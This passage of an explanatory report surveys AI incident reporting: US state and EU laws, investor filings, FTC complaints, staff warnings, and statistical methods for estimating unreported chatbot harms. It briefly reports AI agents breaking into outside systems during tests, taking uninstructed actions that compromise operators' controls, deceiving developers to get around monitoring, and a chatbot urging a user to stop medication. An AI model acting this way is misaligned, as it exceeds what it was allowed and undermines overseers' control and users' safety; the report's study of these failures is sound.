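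Google's case is better evidence that a private report can lead to a repair. Irregular told Sabin that it had fixed all known issues on its side "weeks ago", before anyone had reported on Gemini. Google said it had contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to the tests. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar incidents, so the same weakness was getting publicity before Google's case did.

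These repairs mostly limit what a model can reach during a test. They may prevent another break-in without changing the model's tendency to go beyond its instructions, which could matter once customers give the model internet access.

### What the laws require

Fischer and Presta write that no US federal law clearly requires developers to report such break-ins. Three states and the EU have passed laws that require some reports.

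| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier (the most advanced) models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
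| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, postponed | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly, limiting it to four types. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) that leads to death or injury. The second is a loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law limits to dangers such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception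 during a test the developer designed to provoke it doesn't count.

California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI. The break-in probably fell outside the definition because it caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. Only the deception clause is open to much argument, and it would require evidence that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that a catastrophe had become materially more likely.

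Fischer and Presta conclude that no agent break-in so far has clearly met this standard. If they are right, the shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois wouldn't have produced a report either. California could still act without a report, and on November 16 it sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reported in "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards".

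In the EU, OpenAI notified the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But whether the company had to report anything is disputed. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face attack arguably had none of these consequences. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

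The White House's language on incident reporting has been stronger than its legal requirements. After Anthropic's October disclosures, a federal task force said AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy the harm. It called this "not optional" but named no penalty, as Curi, Caputo and Fried reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026). Days later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that defines incidents much more broadly. As Hoefer describes it, an incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near misses. Under that definition the visa applications look like an incident, though no law required Anthropic to report them.

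### Everyday harm below the threshold

Thresholds like California's suit a regulator that wants to hear mainly about disasters. Suppose a chatbot's wrong advice costs 20,000 people $1,000 each in welfare benefits. The total, $20 million, is 2 percent of California's threshold for property damage. Even a larger loss probably wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk, because the law also limits the kinds of behavior that qualify.

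The laws also leave out most companies. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticize New York for choosing which models to cover based on how much money and computing power went into training them. A small model can do a lot of damage if it controls a computer or works in a hospital. They cite a demonstration at the University of Toronto in which AI models that anyone can download powered a worm, a program that spreads from device to device. The original developer of such a model may never see what it does on someone else's machine, and so couldn't report it even if required to.

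Article 73 of the AI Act could require companies to report everyday harms. The Act treats software for hiring and for judging creditworthiness as high-risk, and its definition of a serious incident includes breaches of fundamental rights. If a lender's scoring model illegally disadvantaged an ethnic group, that could therefore count as a serious incident even if no one was injured. But the company would first have to detect the bias and link it to the system, and the duty to report won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

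### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had themselves reported only 33 of 1,901 incidents. As an easier test, they also checked whether a company's filings had mentioned the type of risk at all.

The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in AI incidents. They used language models to sort the incidents and the filings' warnings into 24 types of risk, and compared the results with human coding of samples. For each of the 1,901 incidents, they checked the filings in force when it occurred and the company's next filing.

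| | Earlier filings mentioned the risk | Earlier filings did not |
|---|---|---|
| Next filing mentioned it | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Next filing did not | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, mentioned this type of risk in both its filing before the incident and its filing after it. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, but Alphabet didn't mention this type of harm in either filing.

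Across the data, filings mentioned the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2 percent of social harms, such as disinformation, surveillance and concentrated power. To test whether companies had simply listed more risks of system failure, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year. By chance, the filings would have warned in advance of 29 percent of the social harms, but they did so for only 1 percent.

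Allmendinger and colleagues argue that a harm appears in a company's filings mainly when it could cost the company money. A person who suffers discrimination can sue, but few people have a legal claim over a weaker press, which harms everyone a little. The company's size may matter too. Amazon's filings had warned of the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, perhaps because one injured warehouse worker makes little difference to the profits of such a large company.

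The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Some of that improvement may be superficial, because almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. The study leaves out companies that weren't publicly traded, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and takes its incidents from news-based databases.

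Some evidence suggests that disclosure to investors can lead to repairs. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. But unlike those safety records, which describe past events, AI filings mostly warn of what might happen. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to add details of the incident, such as the product or the harm, to an existing warning. A reader of the other filings couldn't tell from those warnings whether anything had gone wrong, let alone whether the company had fixed it.

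### Complaints to a consumer regulator

Chatbot users and their relatives can complain to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). WIRED obtained 200 complaints about ChatGPT from the agency and reported on them in October 2025 in "People Who Say They're Experiencing AI Psychosis Beg the FTC for Help". Many of the complaints were about ordinary consumer problems, such as subscriptions that people couldn't cancel. In seven, people alleged that the chatbot had contributed to delusions, paranoia or a spiritual crisis.

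One report came from a mother in Utah, who wrote in March 2025 that ChatGPT was telling her son not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. This channel can therefore reveal harm that the user doesn't recognize. The report also came early, in the same month OpenAI's executives were receiving strange emails from users and about three months before major press coverage.

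But 200 complaints in more than two years is very few for a product with hundreds of millions of users. To complain, people have to know that the FTC takes complaints about chatbots and believe that writing to it is worth the effort. The agency adds complaints to a database that law enforcement agencies can search, but it doesn't resolve individual cases, so a developer may never hear about a complaint. The public learned of these 200 only because a journalist asked for them.

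In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. Lawsuits and press reports had already drawn attention to the subject, so it is hard to say how much the complaints contributed to the order.

### Warnings from staff

Employees often know about a failure before any regulator does. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections didn't cover them well because those protections focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks they worried about weren't yet regulated.

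SB 53 fills part of this gap. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report violations of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report such concerns internally and keep them informed about the response. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a customer service worker who keeps seeing the same dangerous answer might not qualify.

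The subject of the warning also matters. The OpenAI testers who thought the flattering version of GPT-4o felt slightly off would have struggled to describe it as a catastrophic risk. Current and former employees did not describe the problem to the New York Times until months after the update.

The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups of aviation workers, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). With a separate program for each job, the agency can ask people about what they are likely to have seen. It can also collect many minor observations that nobody would risk a career to publicize.

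### The case for and against confidentiality

A company is more likely to describe its mistakes frankly if the description won't be used against it. Hoefer points out that a good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to establish. Wei and Heim similarly argue that companies won't volunteer much to a regulator that might fine them for what they disclose.

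Confidentiality can also protect victims. Anthropic left the organizations' names out of its October report at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A family reporting a teenager's suicide attempt would have even stronger reasons to want privacy.

People who could learn from a confidential report may never see it. Irregular ran the tests in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into outside systems. Each developer could have treated its own case as an isolated accident, but someone who knew about all of them would have looked at how Irregular and the developers set up the tests. Public disclosure also led Anthropic to search its records. A confidential warning to every developer might have had the same effect, but only if someone had been responsible for sending it.

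Secrecy also reduces the pressure to fix failures. Under Article 73, reports go to public authorities, not the public. An authority can demand corrective action, but customers who don't know about a failure can't respond by switching to a safer product, and outside researchers can't check whether the failure has stopped. SB 53 exempts companies' incident reports from public-records requests and requires an annual summary with anonymized, combined information. The summary may reveal a pattern if there are many reports, but with only one or two a year, it would be hard to publish anything useful without revealing who was involved.

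A compromise would be to keep names and dangerous details confidential while publishing the type of failure, its cause and whether the company has fixed it. There is much less reason to keep those facts secret, although security flaws may need a delay before publication.

### Three proposals for better reporting

Proposals for improving these laws differ mainly in which missing reports they are meant to obtain. GovAI wants better information about frontier models, so its brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would have covered most of the 2026 cases. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, rules on which records developers must keep, and more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its operator. To encourage early reports, it suggests trying safe harbors, which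 protect companies from some penalties if they come forward.

Wei and Heim are more doubtful that one system can serve every purpose. They compared reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and healthcare, and found that systems rarely combine learning from accidents with punishing those responsible. The two goals need different designs, because an engineer who wants to share a near miss needs protection from fines, while someone harmed by a company may want it fined. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that policymakers might need separate systems.

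The case for having several types of reporter rests on more than fairness, because each may know something the others don't. A study of aircraft collisions with wildlife estimated that 91 percent of collisions were reported. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports in the federal database and added information to another 7 percent that had also come from elsewhere, though most reports still came through one main system. With AI, a hospital might know that a patient had fallen ill while the developer knew which version of the chatbot had answered, and explaining the incident would require information from both.

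Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from model developers to the companies that use their models. They would also judge risk by what a system can do and where it operates, not just by the cost of training it. They think the RAISE Act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, so they propose clear rules on conflicts of interest and infrastructure that makes reporting less burdensome. They add that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, which would make an AI agent's account of an incident unreliable.

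GovAI's system would probably still miss the wrong advice about welfare benefits, because the error is neither a serious incident nor a near miss in the usual sense. Wei and Heim's additional reporters, or Matias and Zhang's wider supply chain, would be more likely to catch it. But a system open to every chatbot error could get so many reports that its staff would have to ignore most of them, as some bug bounty programs already do.

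GovAI's brief deals most directly with repair. Its proposal would require developers to plan how to fix a failure, have someone check that they had carried out the plan, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. For the Medicare break-in, that would mean checking OpenAI's testing safeguards as well as the portal. Services Australia could confirm the repair to its own server, but it would need access to OpenAI's records to confirm that the safeguards had been fixed.

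## Estimating the failures that go unreported

Even a well-designed reporting law would miss some failures, so finding out how often an AI system fails requires estimating how many failures go unreported. Epidemiologists and criminologists have estimated unreported diseases and crimes for decades. Mengesha and colleagues have tried to do the same for chatbots and self-harm.

### Chatbot conversations about self-harm

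The quantity to be estimated is the number of conversations per year in which a US user sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. A conversation counts whether or not the user was hurt.

The news-based databases contained few examples. A language model found 2 full matches in the AI Incident Database (AIID) for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, only 6 concerned individual people, while 3 were safety tests in which a chatbot gave bad answers and 3 described a general pattern. In the OECD's monitor (AIM), only 1 individual case for 2024 and 3 for 2025 remained after cleaning.

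To estimate what the databases missed, the researchers started from the number of people who use chatbots. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, about 18 percent of them in the United States. After scaling up for other companies' chatbots, the researchers estimated that weekly US users rose from 34 million to 243 million. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that rate to their US estimates, which gave about 51,000 people a week at the start of the period and 365,000 at the end. That adds up to about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

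Finally, Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often ChatGPT responded poorly in these conversations. Their estimates were 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, after GPT-5 came out, and 8 percent from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Poor responses (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million |
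| Share with a poor response | 60% | 33% |
| Full matches in the AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases in AIM after cleaning | 1 | 3 |

The share of conversations that went badly fell by almost half, but the total still rose by two-thirds because use tripled.

The databases mostly count deaths and injuries, while the estimate of 4 million counts responses, and nobody knows how many of those responses led to an injury. Dividing AIM's 3 cases by 4 million therefore doesn't give an under-reporting rate. To calculate one, researchers would need both figures to count the same thing, such as the number of people who hurt themselves after a chatbot responded poorly.

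### How much depends on OpenAI's figures

The estimate relies mainly on one company's measurements of its own product. The fall from 60 to 33 percent also depends on rates the researchers assumed. They assumed a rate of 60 percent for every month until July 2025, so the 2024 result had to be 60 percent. The 2025 result is an average of the three assumed rates, weighted by use.

Those rates come from tests for which OpenAI chose examples likely to provoke bad answers, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Ordinary conversations may go wrong much less often. If the true rate were a tenth as high in both years, there would have been 240,000 poor responses in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, but the rate would have fallen by the same proportion as in the tests. Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than totals because an error that stays the same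 from year to year cancels out when the years are compared.

The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. The assumed rates imply that poor responses became 87 percent rarer between GPT-4o and the October version of GPT-5, but clinicians who graded the two models' answers for OpenAI found only 52 percent fewer undesired ones. If the rate had dropped by 52 percent in August and stayed there, 2025 would have had about 5 million poor responses, or roughly 43 percent of relevant conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* reports that, in a different set of tests, failures in the self-harm intent category fell from 12.6 to 6.7 percent between the August and October versions. All of these results show progress, but they all come from OpenAI.

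The 0.15 percent figure has problems too. It counts users per week, so someone who had five such conversations in a week counts once, and someone who returned to one conversation over three weeks counts three times. It covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, which is narrower than seeking support about self-harm. The researchers also applied it to both years and every chatbot, although Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, may have had a larger share of users in crisis.

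Detection errors matter a great deal when the thing being counted is so rare. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged 0.05 percent of all users, a third of the 0.15 percent would be false alarms. The software can also miss cases. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that harmful content had got past its blocks, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe it was. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

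The databases don't provide an independent check. The language model also estimated how many instances of harm each AIID entry covered, and the estimated total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries account for nearly all of the increase, and one of them is based on OpenAI's own statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to express the uncertainty with a simulation. They let each estimate of poor responses be wrong by a factor of about two and each estimate of relevant conversations by a factor of 1.5. The simulation gave 59 percent weight to the conclusion that use had grown while the rate of harm fell, 10 percent to the conclusion that both had risen, and 32 percent to neither conclusion. The researchers chose the factors by rough judgment, so these weights are less precise than they look.

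### Correcting for exposure

Dividing harms by exposure is more reliable when the count of harms doesn't depend on news coverage. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving vehicles, including those that deploy an airbag or send someone to the hospital. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reported crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles.

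The weak point is the 2025 mileage, which the researchers extrapolated from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and from two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49 and 68 percent. Using only the lower share gives about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and using only the higher gives about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion that the rate fell holds despite the uncertainty about mileage.

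Sometimes there is no usable measure of exposure. For wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, Mengesha and colleagues found a handful of documented cases a year and about 60,000 searches by federal agencies over several years. State and local police carry out most searches, but nobody systematically counts them. The researchers therefore declined to say whether the technology was becoming more or less dangerous. They recommend abstaining whenever experts can't agree on an estimate or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Exposure to deliberate attacks is especially hard to measure because scammers don't report their failed attempts.

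### Using the overlap between two lists

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many cases are missing from two incomplete lists. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. If half do, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake. For two lists of incidents, the estimated total is:

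N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases on each list and m is the number on both. *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (Banks, Couzens and Planty) applied the method to killings by American police over eight years between 2003 and 2011. A Justice Department program recorded 3,620 killings and the FBI recorded 3,385. Both lists included 1,681 of the killings, so the formula gives a total of about 7,290. After some adjustments, the official estimate was 7,427, with 28 percent of those killings on neither list.

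The formula assumes that being on one list makes a case no more likely to be on the other. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, explain why this was implausible. In 26 states, the Justice Department program relied entirely on the media to find cases, and a killing that attracted journalists was probably also more likely to reach the FBI's list. Such dependence makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Lum and Ball measured the dependence between similar lists in Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria, where they had three or more lists to compare. If the American lists were similarly dependent, the total would be about 10,000 killings, with nearly half on neither list.

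The problem would probably be worse for AI incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues think two of them, the AIID and AIM, draw on substantially the same sources. Suppose 1,000 failures occur, newspapers cover 100 of them, and each database picks up 60 of those 100, with 36 appearing in both. The formula gives 60 × 60 / 36 = 100, the number that newspapers covered. The other 900 had no chance of entering either database, so the overlap contains no information about them.

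Unrecognized duplicates cause the opposite error. If researchers in this example missed 12 of the 36 matches because the databases described the events differently, the estimate would rise from 100 to 150. AIM often splits one event into several entries, which makes such mistakes more likely.

Capture-recapture doesn't work when one list contains the other. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a collection of aviation accident records, planned a capture-recapture estimate using two well-known accident databases but dropped it because the corpus had already absorbed both. The overlap would have measured only how well its software copied files. Comparing the AIID with the MIT AI Incident Tracker would fail for the same reason, because the tracker takes its incidents from the AIID.

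Lists from unrelated sources work better. Medical Xpress (2017) describes a Harvard study of police killings that paired The Guardian's list, compiled from media reports, with official death certificates. An AI researcher could similarly compare a news-based database with hospital records or complaints to a regulator, if the records contained enough detail to match individual cases.

A single database can also help estimate what goes unreported if its editors record where each report came from. In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Zens and Sigman (2026) sorted the sources in one database of migrant deaths into four groups: international organizations, governments, charities and the media. Their model allows for dependence between the groups and for deadlier incidents being easier to notice. They estimate that the database contains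 53 to 72 percent of deadly incidents and 62 to 81 percent of deaths. The share of deaths is higher because small incidents are the most likely to go unrecorded.

The AIID already receives news articles, legal filings, academic papers and social media posts, so a similar analysis might be possible. It would still estimate only the incidents that the AIID's contributors could plausibly have found. Zens and Sigman limit their own claim in the same way. They also note that a source missing from a record may still have reported the event, because the database's staff may not have recorded that report.

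### Setting bounds on what is missing

When the lists are too closely related for capture-recapture, researchers can work out which totals are possible under different assumptions about the missing cases. Banks and colleagues did this for police agencies that had sent in no reports. They estimated a total of 7,427 killings if those agencies had none, and 9,937 if they had as many as comparable agencies that did report.

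Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017), in *Correction*, note that Lum and Ball adjusted for dependence between the lists but not for agencies that sent in nothing. An estimate that accounted for both could exceed 10,000.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends using bounds with AI incident databases to test whether more automated systems cause more harm or only appear to because of what gets recorded. The same idea applies to the mix of failures a developer sees. Suppose 30 percent of reported failures involve discrimination, and a share *u* of all failures goes unreported. The share of all failures that involve discrimination is then between (1 − *u*) × 0.3, if none of the unreported failures do, and (1 − *u*) × 0.3 + *u*, if all of them do.

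| Failures that nobody reported | Lowest possible share involving discrimination | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 37% |
| 50% | 15% | 65% |
| 94% | 2% | 96% |

If most failures go unreported, a researcher can learn almost nothing from the reports alone about what share of all failures each type makes up. The range of possible shares can be narrowed only by adding an assumption. For example, if half of all failures go unreported, and between 15 and 60 percent of those involve discrimination, then the share of all failures that involve discrimination is between about 23 and 45 percent. The assumption could be wrong, but readers can see it and dispute it.

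### Random samples and surveys

A random sample can find failures without waiting for anyone to report them. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) used one to check hospitals' internal reporting systems. The office had identified 299 harms in a nationally representative sample of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, according to OR Manager's *Nearly half of hospital patient harm events go unreported, OIG reveals* (2025). Investigators then checked whether the hospitals had recorded these harms and found that they had missed half, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*.

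The hospitals' explanations resemble those of AI companies that exclude content problems from their bounties. According to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, in Becker's Hospital Review, staff did not consider the event to be harm in 46 percent of the missed cases because it was a known complication or side effect. In another 20 percent, they said it was hard to tell the harm from the patient's underlying disease. They agreed that they should have recorded the event in only 8 percent of the missed cases. Simply encouraging staff to report more would therefore have recovered few of the missing cases, because in most of them staff had trouble identifying the cause of the harm or the event fell outside the hospital's definition of harm.

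An earlier HHS OIG report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that hospitals had captured only 14 percent of harms. Some of the apparent improvement may be because the newer study also counted harms that hospitals had recorded in other surveillance systems.

The newer study also followed what happened after harms were reported, which is rare. Hospitals investigated few of the harms they had captured, and even fewer led to safety improvements. Rules requiring hospitals to report harms to outside authorities did little to compensate. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had to report 15 of 94 captured harms to federal or state authorities and reported only 5.

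An AI developer could run a similar audit on conversations. Suppose its software flags 10,000 of a million conversations, and reviewers read 500 flagged and 500 unflagged ones, chosen at random. They find 100 failures in the flagged sample and one in the unflagged sample. At those rates, there would be about 2,000 failures among the 10,000 flagged conversations and about as many among the 990,000 unflagged ones. Reviewing only flagged conversations would therefore miss about half of the failures.

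With only one failure in the unflagged sample, however, the number of failures in that group could be anywhere from about 50 to 11,000. The developer would have to read several thousand more conversations to get a useful estimate, and even then would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million conversations. Random audits are therefore best for finding common failures that nobody reports, and are a poor way to look for rare catastrophes.

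Surveys can cover harms that appear only after a conversation ends. They can also measure what share of victims complain, which lets researchers estimate the number of victims from the number of complaints. Mengesha and colleagues cite US surveys in which about 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private group that handles consumer complaints. At that rate, there are about 20 victims for every complaint. The FBI received about 62,000 complaints in 2025 about a type of cryptocurrency scam that it associates with AI-generated media, which would mean more than 1.2 million victims.

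That figure is very rough. The surveys date from 2005 to 2017 and covered consumer fraud in general. People who lose their savings may also complain more often than people who lose $50. Nobody knows how many of the scams used AI. Surveys also miss people who don't know they were harmed.

### Lessons from drug safety and aviation

Drug regulators have relied on voluntary reports for decades, so researchers have had time to measure how many side effects those reports miss. Hazell and Shakir's review, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), collected 37 studies from 12 countries that compared voluntary reports with a more intensive search. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94 percent, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent.

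This range matters more for AI than the median. There are between five and six reactions for every report if 82 percent go unreported, and 50 if 98 percent do. A regulator who applied one multiplier to every drug could be wrong by a factor of nine, and there is no reason to expect the reporting rate for AI failures to be more uniform.

Severe drug reactions aren't always much more likely to be reported. In general practice, the median rate of under-reporting was 95 percent for all reactions and 80 percent for the more serious ones. In hospitals, it was 95 percent even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4 percent of cases reached the national program. But at one Australian center, staff reported 71.6 percent of severe skin reactions.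 An AI developer therefore can't assume it would have heard about a serious failure.

Some drug reactions go unreported because people don't notice them or don't connect them to the drug. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, a survey of health professionals, 38 percent said they had not always reported suspected reactions. Among those who had never reported one, 78 percent said they would have done so if they had recognized one, so an easier form wouldn't have helped them.

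A safety warning or a news story can also prompt a surge in reports about a drug that is no more dangerous than before, which is called stimulated reporting. Dividing the number of reports by sales doesn't remove this effect. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, reports of serious reactions to the US Food and Drug Administration rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. Growth in prescriptions can't explain most of that rise. The drugs may have become more dangerous, doctors may have become more willing to report, or both.

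Comparing voluntary reports with an active search can help separate these explanations. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán et al., 2022) did this for a glaucoma medicine and artificial tears, comparing voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 daily doses in a study that actively looked for them. An AI developer could compare complaints per 10,000 conversations with failures per 10,000 conversations in a random audit. If complaints doubled after a news story while the audited rate stayed the same, attention probably caused the increase.

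Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers send confidential accounts of near misses to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Srivastava and Sah call such systems mature and note that health care AI and content moderation have less standardized equivalents. ASRS reports can show that a hazard exists and how it develops, including how someone prevented an accident. Because workers choose whether to report, the frequency of a hazard can't be estimated from the reports, and the number of distinct events described is at best a lower bound on how many occurred.

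Confidentiality also makes it harder to estimate how many events go unreported. Removing names and flight details protects the people who report, but it makes it hard to match a report with another database's record of the same event, as capture-recapture requires. An AI reporting system could avoid some of this difficulty by having a trusted body match the cases before it removes the identifying details.

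### Using the estimates in triage

A team that knew the inclusion probability of each kind of failure could estimate how often it occurred by dividing the number of reports by that probability. In the invented example from the first section, the developer received ten reports of offensive pictures, which had an inclusion probability of 1 in 100, and one report of wrong advice about welfare benefits, which had an inclusion probability of 1 in 100,000. Dividing gives the true numbers, 1,000 pictures and 100,000 wrong answers. But if the single report about benefits had not arrived, the estimate for wrong advice would have been zero, so this correction works poorly for the failures that people report least.

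Random sampling works better for failures that go unreported. If wrong benefits advice and an offensive picture both occurred among 20 million conversations, a random sample of 5,000 would contain about 25 cases of the advice and probably not the picture, which the developer would learn about from complaints.

Rough estimates are sometimes enough to set priorities. Suppose a team has 200 reports of a privacy error and believes that users report 10 to 50 percent of such errors. That implies 400 to 2,000 errors. The team also has five reports of wrong medical advice and believes that users report 0.01 to 0.1 percent of such cases, which implies 5,000 to 50,000 cases. The ranges don't overlap, so the bad advice is more common under any of these assumptions. The team would still have to decide how much worse one privacy error is than one piece of bad advice.

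A developer could also reserve part of its repair effort for failures found by random sampling, though this proposal is untested. A team that can fix 50 flaws a month might choose 40 by ordinary triage and draw the other 10 at random from the failures its audit found. If staff picked those 10 themselves, they would probably favor vivid cases again. The draw could give more weight to serious failures, as long as the team set the weights in advance.

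The reserve should cover repairs as well as audits. The hospital study suggests why, since even the harms hospitals had recorded seldom led to improvements. A developer that sampled conversations without setting aside engineers' time for repairs might identify failures accurately but leave them unfixed.

The main drawback is that some of the 10 repairs would go to trivial problems while complaints about worse ones waited. The team should therefore be able to postpone the reserved work to deal with urgent dangers. A small company might reserve only one repair in 20. After a few months, the team could compare how many people each group of repairs had helped and adjust the share. It could also check whether it fixed failures that had caused an outcry more often than equally serious ones that only the audit had found.
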